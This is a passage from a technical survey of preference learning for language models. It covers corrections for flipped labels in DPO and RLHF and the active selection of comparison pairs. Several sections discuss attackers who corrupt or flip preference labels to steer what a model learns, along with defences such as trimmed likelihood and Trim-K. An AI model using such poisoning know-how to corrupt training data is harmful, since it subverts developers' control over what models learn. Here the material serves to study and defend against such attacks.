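Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, replaces the loss L(g) with (1 − p)L(g) + pL(−g), which equals L(g) + pg. Here p is the assumed share of flipped labels and g is the model's log-odds for the recorded choice. At p = 0.2, training raises the probability of the recorded choice if it is below 80% and lowers it if it is above. This prevents extreme confidence in any single label, which helps when a network could otherwise memorise its training data. But smoothing doesn't correct the flipped labels. If everyone prefers the same answer, flipping 20% of the labels makes the preference look like 80%, and smoothing lowers the fitted figure to 68%.

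A third option is to include the flips in the probability of the recorded choice and minimise

$$-\log\big[(1-p)\,\sigma(g)+p\,\sigma(-g)\big].$$

With the right p and unlimited data, this loss is smallest at the true preference probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average differs from the loss on clean data, but this bias alone is a weak objection. The practical drawback is that the loss flattens out for labels to which the model gives very low probability, so a model that starts out confidently wrong gets little correction. The table shows how strongly one label moves the model under each loss at p = 0.2.

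| Probability the model gives the recorded choice | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Flips in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 98% | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

### What the correction costs

The corrected loss is right on average but varies more from label to label. Its standard deviation for a pair with gap g is

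$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{1-2p}\,|g|,$$

or 0.67|g| at p = 0.2 and 2.4|g| at p = 0.4. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels. That factor is 2.8 at p = 0.2 and 25 at p = 0.4.

The bound applies most directly to a language model in which only the last layer is trained, so the features of each answer stay fixed. For a full network, the bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. The guarantee on the trained model's quality also requires the starting model's answers to vary in every feature.

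Robust DPO's pull also never falls below p/(1 − 2p), however confident the model is. A network that can memorise individual labels could therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gap for every pair, including the wrongly labelled ones. The proofs avoid this by limiting the size of the weights.

The developer must also know p. Suppose its true value is 0.2 and a pair has a true gap of 1. Assuming p = 0.1 gives a fitted gap of 0.72, which is closer than the 0.57 fitted without correction. Assuming p = 0.3 gives 1.7, and if people prefer one answer more than 83% of the time, the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows without limit. It is therefore safer to underestimate p than to overestimate it. Developers can't determine p from annotator agreement alone, because some disagreement comes from near-ties, which Bradley-Terry already allows for.

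Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, took 10,000 of the rest, flipped each label with probability 0.4, and trained on the result. The table gives the average reward of the resulting reviews. The second row uses a separate reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

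| Training | Clean labels, ordinary loss | Flipped, ordinary loss | Flipped, label smoothing | Flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

This confirms that the correction works when the flips have exactly the form it assumes. Label smoothing helped the reward model but made DPO worse.

They also trained on HH-RLHF without adding any flips. They tried four values of p and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out labels, which contain errors too. Other language models then judged the trained models' answers against the dataset's chosen ones. With GPT-2 large, robust DPO raised the win rate over the starting model's by 24.3%, compared with 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for label smoothing. With Llama-2-7b, the gains were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%. Both models are now outdated, so only the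 comparison between methods is still of interest. It shows a moderate gain for robust DPO on natural errors.

### When some pairs are likelier to be wrong

People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, therefore gives each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_x$. It uses the loss that includes flips in the probability of the recorded choice, with $\varepsilon_x$ in place of p. A label's pull is then

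$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(g)}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(g)+\varepsilon_x}\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big).$$

This is the ordinary pull when $\varepsilon_x$ is 0. The pull is zero at ½, where the label carries no information, and reverses above ½, so the model learns the opposite of the label.

A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the rewards it implies for them. After a warm-up phase, training alternates between the regression and the language model. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

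The labels alone are not enough to distinguish flips from uncertain preferences. A response preferred 90% of the time wins 70% of the labels when 25% of them are flipped, the same share as a response preferred 70% of the time with no flips. FA-DPO can separate the two cases only by assuming that flips depend on a few features in a simple way. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the regression learns the right flip probabilities if the preferences are accurate. Neither result guarantees that training both together will succeed.

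The features also don't include which answer is longer, only the average length and the size of the difference in length. So the regression can learn that people make more mistakes on long answers, but not that their mistakes favour the longer one.

The main tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI system. Xu and colleagues removed close pairs, which left 42,400 of 61,100, and then flipped some of the labels. A randomly chosen logistic model of the pairs' features selected which labels to flip, and FA-DPO could use only the length features to detect them. The table shows accuracy on unflipped test pairs, then the win rate against the starting model, both in per cent. The row without added flips uses the full training set and all the features.

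| Model and share flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, none | 68.2 / 67.0 | 67.2 / 66.7 | 70.1 / 65.6 | 73.1 / 66.9 |
| Pythia-1B, 20% | 58.6 / 56.4 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 69.8 / 66.9 |
| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 73.9 / 62.9 | 75.2 / 64.5 | 74.0 / 59.8 | 78.8 / 65.1 |
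| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0 / 56.1 | 65.7 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.2 / 34.6 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

FA-DPO loses almost no accuracy when the share of flipped labels rises from 20% to 40%. The test flipped every label whose flip probability was above 0.8 and no others, which makes this result less surprising, because a method that learns the rule can flip those labels back. Robust DPO assumes one flip rate for all pairs, and with 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy with Pythia-1B fell below chance.

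Without added flips, FA-DPO's accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the next-best method's, and its win rate was no better than DPO's. On HH_Golden, where the chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart, it gained less than half a point on both measures. All three models predate 2025. The win rates are also hard to interpret, since DPO's rose from 56% to 64% as its training labels got worse.

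A different approach makes no assumption about which features lead to mistakes. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers and give each comparison i a corruption term $\delta_i$ of its own. In its simplest form, the method minimises

$$\sum_i \big[L(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|\big].$$

A positive $\delta_i$ explains away a label that contradicts the model, but the penalty λ keeps most $\delta_i$ at zero. With the best $\delta_i$, each label's pull on the model is at most λ. For example, if λ = 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 2%, $\delta_i$ is 3.9 and the label's pull is 0.5 instead of 0.98. Labels that the model gives a probability above 50% are unaffected.

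Bukharin and colleagues prove that this method recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, wrong labels might increase from 100 in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million, which lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. The theorem doesn't cover a steady 5% error rate, which is more plausible for paid annotators. They report that the method made rewards more robust to several kinds of disturbance in robot control and text generation, with negligible extra computation.

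### When an adversary corrupts a share of the data

Label flips chosen by an attacker do more harm than the same number of random flips. In the usual worst-case model, an attacker can see the whole dataset and replace any fraction η of the comparisons, including both the answers and the labels.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) estimates the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. This method looks for the weights θ and the subset S, containing a share 1 − η of the data, that fit each other best:

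$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\max_{|S|=(1-\eta)N}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

Trimming discards the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and these can include honest ones. Suppose people choose the better of two answers 88% of the time and nobody has tampered with their labels. If η is 10%, trimming removes most of the 12% of labels that favor the worse answer, and the fitted gap between the answers rises from 2 to 3.8.

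Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, prove how the remaining loss in performance depends on η when several agents learn together. With N comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is of order

$$\eta+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\quad\text{with full coverage},\qquad \sqrt{\eta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\quad\text{with partial coverage}.$$

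Full coverage means the data vary in every direction of the feature space. In this case, the exponent of η is very slightly below 1. Partial coverage means the data include the behaviour of a good solution and the behaviour when any single agent departs from it. Nika and colleagues report that the bounds for a single learner depend on η in the same way.

The bounds also grow as coverage decreases, because corrupted comparisons can be concentrated on a feature that few uncorrupted ones test. If only 1% of pairs differ in whether the answers cite sources, corrupting that 1% could determine what the model learns about citations.

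More data shrinks only the 1/√N term. With a million comparisons, this term is 0.001, while a corruption rate of η = 1% contributes 0.01 with full coverage and 0.1 with partial coverage. Collecting four million comparisons would not reduce either contribution, because the attacker corrupts 1% of the new data too.

No algorithm can entirely avoid errors from wrong labels. If a dataset shows people choosing answer A over B 47.5% of the time, and an attacker may have changed 5% of the labels, the true figure could be as high as 52.5%, so nobody can tell from the labels which answer people prefer, however many there are. The filter for malicious voters in the last section avoids this problem by linking each voter's answers across pairs, which isn't possible with anonymous labels.

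These guarantees are still far from practical use. They apply only when rewards are weighted sums of known features, and both methods that achieve the bounds above need too much computation. Nika and colleagues reduce the computation by accepting a weaker kind of equilibrium between the agents.

Corruption is more damaging when the goal is to avoid rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that learns over T rounds and tries to improve the average of its worst outcomes, a share α of the total. An adversary can flip at most C labels. Like Di and colleagues' algorithm for dueling bandits, theirs gives less weight to comparisons about which the system was uncertain. With d features, the regret is at most of order

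$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. If the system considers only the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the overall average, the term for honest noise grows 4.5 times and the term for lies 20 times. The extra damage arises because an error about a rare bad outcome hardly affects the overall average but counts up to 1/α times as much in the average of the worst cases. Ni and Lai report that, in experiments with four kinds of attack, the weights consistently lowered regret compared with an unweighted robust version.

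### Limiting the damage from a fixed number of flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for DPO with fixed features when an attacker flips at most K of N labels. If v is the difference between the features of two answers, flipping their label changes the gradient by βv, whatever the model has learned so far. A developer can therefore calculate the size of this change, s = β‖v‖, for each label before training, without knowing whether the label is right.

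Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest s and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to find the flipped labels. If δ is the largest s among the remaining pairs, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Removing pairs also loses correct information, and pairs with the largest feature differences are often the most informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have s = 1.5, the rest have s = 0.3, and K is 100. Without a defence, the flips can shift the gradient by up to 0.15. Trim-K reduces this to 0.03, but removing the pairs can shift the gradient by up to 0.18. The explicit bound on the total shift is never below the corresponding bound for plain DPO, so the theory alone doesn't show that trimming helps. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps the high-impact pairs but gives them less weight.

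Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of human choices, with 30% of the labels flipped. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each trained model was from one trained by DPO on the clean labels. When the flips fell on the highest-impact pairs, the distance was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because it removes exactly those pairs.

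In one test, labels were flipped to steer the model towards a particular target, and training included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The distance from the clean model was then 0.130 for DPO, 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 for Trim-K, so trimming added little to the penalty. Across three datasets, both trimming methods with the penalty came closer to the clean model than DPO did when 20 to 30% of labels were flipped. When fewer labels were flipped, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

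The developer has to set an upper limit for K. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards more good data or reduces its influence. Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common such attacks are. For models without fixed features, they have only preliminary results with small networks.

### Do artificial flips resemble human mistakes?

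Random flips affect clear and close pairs equally often, but people make more mistakes on close pairs. Xu and colleagues, and Chowdhury and colleagues in their film-review test, removed the close pairs before adding flips. Their tests therefore contain many errors on clear pairs, where a wrong label affects training most, and few of the errors that people are most likely to make. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for mistakes on close pairs, so a correction probably has less to fix in real data than these tests suggest. FA-DPO's gains were small when no flips were added, which fits this explanation.

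Artificial flips also leave out biases that people share. If annotators favour long answers, the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, so a method that learned the bias would appear more accurate than one that removed it. Correcting flips also doesn't help when the label is right but both answers are poor. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, treat such low-quality examples as a separate kind of noise from wrongly ordered pairs.

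Genuine disagreement is even harder to handle because it can look the same as error. Suppose the minority who want short answers supplied most of the labels for one recognisable type of prompt. FA-DPO could estimate a flip probability above ½ for those prompts and train the model on the opposite of what these people chose. Tests with artificially flipped labels can't reveal this problem because every flipped label is wrong by construction.

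A more realistic test could use a dataset with many choices per pair; *Artificial Hivemind*, for example, collected 25. Developers could train on one randomly drawn choice per pair and measure accuracy against the majority of the rest. The errors would be ones people actually made, although the test would still count a minority's preferences as mistakes.

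## Does choosing the pairs help when training language models?

A developer who is still collecting labels can choose which pairs to pay for, as well as correct the labels afterward as described in the last section. In theory, choosing pairs can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, both when ranking a list and when learning a reward from features, but experiments with language models have had mixed results. In one, a model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs was better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. In another, chosen pairs usually did no better than the same number of random pairs, and sometimes did much worse.

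### The selection loop

Most selection methods repeat the same steps:

1. Sample a batch of prompts.
2. Generate several answers to each prompt, with the model in training or with other models.
3. Score the candidate pairs by how much their labels seem likely to teach.
4. Buy labels for the pairs with the highest scores.
5. Update the language model, the reward model or both.

Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and the developer may pay to have only one of them labeled. Random selection needs only two answers per prompt and no scoring, so it takes much less compute.

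The methods differ mainly in the score, or selection signal. One signal is policy entropy, which measures how unsure the language model is about what to write. Methods estimate it by sampling answers and averaging −log π(y|x), so a request for a poem scores higher than a request for the capital of France. This quantity is a sum over the answer's words, so prompts with long answers also score higher unless the estimate is corrected for length. A model can also be unsure which of two poems to write even when people like them equally.

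The reward margin is the estimated difference in reward between two answers. It can come from a reward model or from the implicit rewards of a model trained with DPO. Some methods select pairs with small margins, and others select pairs with large ones.

Ensemble disagreement requires several reward models. Each predicts the chance that people prefer the first answer in a pair, and the disagreement is the variance of these predictions. The table shows predictions that two reward models might make for three pairs.

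| Pair | First model's prediction | Second model's prediction | Average margin | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 95% | 99% | 3.8 | 0.0004 |

Ranking pairs by smallest margin places A and B equally, although A may be a true tie. Ranking by ensemble disagreement places B first, as does the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun, which subtracts the margin from the uncertainty. Ranking by largest margin places C first, whose label is almost certain in advance.

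Preference variance (PVar) scores a whole prompt instead of a pair. For n sampled answers it is

$$\text{PVar}(x)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)-\tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

PVar is zero when all the answers are equally good and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when every pair has an obvious winner. If one of five answers has a reward of 5 and the others have 0, PVar is 0.10. If two have 5 and three have 0, PVar is 0.15, although the largest margin is 5 in both cases.

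### When random pairs did as well or better

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random selection with one active policy in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the answers. The active policy keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest margin between the model's implicit rewards. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples each from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges.

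They report average win rates against the starting model for 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Choosing pairs at random gave the higher average in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge.

| Task and model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
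| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

On UltraFeedback, the actively trained model was about level with the model before any preference training.

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active policy, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time is a strong objection to active selection when a model supplies the labels, but a weaker one when people do. If people label 64 pairs per cycle at three minutes each, the labels take more than three hours of work, so another three minutes of computing hardly matters.

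Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses, in which training ruins a model's general abilities, but the evidence is weak. On the harmlessness task with a judge called Beaver, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points on standard benchmarks with random pairs and none with actively selected pairs. The 9.6-point loss is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 15.9, roughly what one would see if one run lost 29 points and the other two lost nothing. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B appears to have collapsed under active selection with one judge and under random selection with another.

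These collapses also show that a win rate can be misleading. In one run with Beaver, the average length of Gemma-2B's answers fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%.

The policy that Oh and colleagues call uncertainty-based selects prompts for uncertainty, but then favours the pairs on which the model is already most confident. As the last section explained, a label that agrees with a confident model barely changes it. The study is good evidence against this policy, but it didn't test ensemble disagreement or any rule that favours near-ties.

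A similar policy did help in mathematics. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for selecting pairs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After four rounds of training, a model's accuracy had risen from 23.5% to 34.6% with random pairs, 36.6% with entropy, 37.3% with a rule based on how certain the model's preferences are, and 39.4% with entropy and certainty combined. On MATH, a harder set, random selection was slightly ahead of the other three after the first round.

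The full method of Xu and colleagues reached 43.6% on GSM8K, but that lead doesn't isolate the effect of choosing pairs, because the method also trains on pairs that the model labels itself, marking its most frequent final answer as better than its least frequent one.

### Choosing answers of very different quality

Large margins worked much better when they came from a separate reward model and the candidate answers varied more. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models from 12 families answered each prompt. An ensemble of reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a language model judge scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average score won, and the ensemble learned from the new labels before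 the next batch.

Two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, are designed to pick answers that differ widely in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between an optimistic estimate of one answer's quality and a pessimistic estimate of the other's. DRTS draws two random sets of rewards from the ensemble's estimated distribution, then pairs the best answer under one set with the worst under the other, and this randomness makes the pairs more varied.

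Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average over four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. They treat differences below 0.008 on the benchmark average and below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise.

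| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
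| Always a large Qwen model over a small one (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

DPO did better on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. The large-gap rules were also among the best with two other training algorithms, IPO and SimPO, though random selection did much better with these once the dataset was large.

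More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. DRTS was also ahead on the other three benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.09.

DeltaQwen pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's answer as better. It collects no labels, yet it gave the best language model with DPO. Much of the benefit of large gaps for DPO may therefore come from showing the model good answers beside bad ones, and little from the preference information in the labels. But the same data produced by far the worst reward model, and DeltaQwen also did badly with IPO and SimPO, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety.

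### Choosing prompts by preference variance

A developer can also save labels by leaving out whole prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each prompt and used an existing reward model to compute the prompt's preference variance (PVar). In their examples, "Are you an AI assistant?" produces near-identical answers, while a question about hacking a computer may produce both refusals and harmful instructions.

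They also prove an upper limit on how strongly a prompt can move the model in a DPO step, proportional to the cube root of PVar. Intuitively, when all answers are about equally good, the labels point either way and their effects cancel out. However, halving PVar lowers the limit by only 21%. The theorem also uses the preferences implied by the model being trained, which are all 50% when DPO starts. Taken literally, the theorem would mean that DPO could never learn anything, so the experiments are better evidence.

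In the main experiment, they trained two models on half the prompts in UltraFeedback and in a set of Chatbot Arena conversations. Models trained on the half with the highest PVar scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 than models trained on a random half, and 1.2 to 2.4 points higher on Arena-Hard, another automatic benchmark. Selecting prompts by PVar also gave a win rate 1 to 2 points higher than selecting them by their largest reward margin, in every combination of two datasets and three reward models. This is probably because one badly scored answer can create a large margin, while PVar depends on all the pairs.

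Guo and colleagues found that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. But they report no result for a random 10%. The model trained on all the data stopped improving after seeing 64% of it, so a much smaller random sample might also have been enough. The method also needs a good reward model to start, which a developer in a new field may not have.

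### Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using reinforcement learning and a reward model with 100 extra output networks. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers with the language model and requested a comparison of the pair for which the 100 networks' outputs differed most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive, this favoured comparing "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", avoiding the useless comparisons between identical answers described earlier.

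With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000, but only part of this tenfold reduction comes from choosing the pairs. The method also updated the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices, whereas ordinary RLHF collected all its pairs from the starting model. In addition, it added a small positive constant to the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing during long runs. When Asghari and colleagues ran the same kind of online training with random pairs, it still did much better than ordinary RLHF, and choosing the pairs improved it further.

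They also predict that a million choices would match a billion under ordinary RLHF. This is very speculative because it extends the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested.

### Why the results differ

One reason is how much the candidates vary. With 30 models of very different sizes, there are 435 possible pairs per prompt, and a selection rule can find an excellent answer and a terrible one. Answers from a single model are more alike, so choosing among them helps less. Variation can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also drew all 16 answers from one model. But they used a separate reward model that estimated its own uncertainty, while the policy in Oh and colleagues' study relied on the rewards implied by the language model being trained.

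Random selection also works better in online training, because the pairs come from the current model and reflect its current mistakes. Pairs from a fixed dataset may concern mistakes the model no longer makes. Comparing online active selection with offline random selection therefore overstates the benefit of choosing the pairs.

Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing the pairs adds little because modern models learn so much before preference training. That doesn't explain why the results of these studies differ, because the models that benefited were mostly larger than those that didn't benefit. They had 7 to 9 billion parameters, in experiments by Melikidze, Guo, Asghari and their colleagues. Whether choosing the pairs helps models with 70 billion parameters or more is an open question.

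Whether choosing the pairs helps depends most on how success is measured. InfoMax, which selects the pairs with the most uncertain preferences, did about as well as random selection for training a reward model but clearly worse for DPO. When two excellent answers differ only slightly, a label on the pair helps a reward model learn a fine distinction, but DPO uses the label to make one excellent answer less likely relative to the other. When the gap in quality is large, DPO instead pushes the language model away from a bad answer.

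The theory of near-ties concerns the first task because it is about predicting which option people prefer in every pair. Zhao and Jun report that their method also helped when a reward model picked the best of several answers, but they do not determine how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

### Labels from people

Almost all the labels in these experiments came from models. The main exception is Zhao and Jun's test on HH-RLHF, where they predicted choices that people had already made. An AI system supplied UltraFeedback's labels, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human. Asghari and colleagues simulated choices with a reward model trained on real human feedback. The noise in these choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and they used the same simulator to measure the final win rates. Xu and colleagues' maths problems have right answers,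 so taste hardly matters.

Human mistakes could change which rule works best. People often guess when two answers are close in quality, which makes those comparisons less informative, but they should make few mistakes when the quality differs a lot. This favours rules that choose pairs with a large gap in quality. However, those rules rely on a reward model to find the gaps. If people and the reward model both favour long answers too much, the rule may keep pairing long answers with short ones and reinforce the bias.

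With human annotators, a developer can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of preference learning, describes methods that select the comparison and the annotator together. When two medical answers are close in quality, a label from a doctor who misreports 5% of preferences gives about five times as much information as one from a layperson who misreports 30%. But the developer has to learn who is reliable on which topic, which also takes labels.
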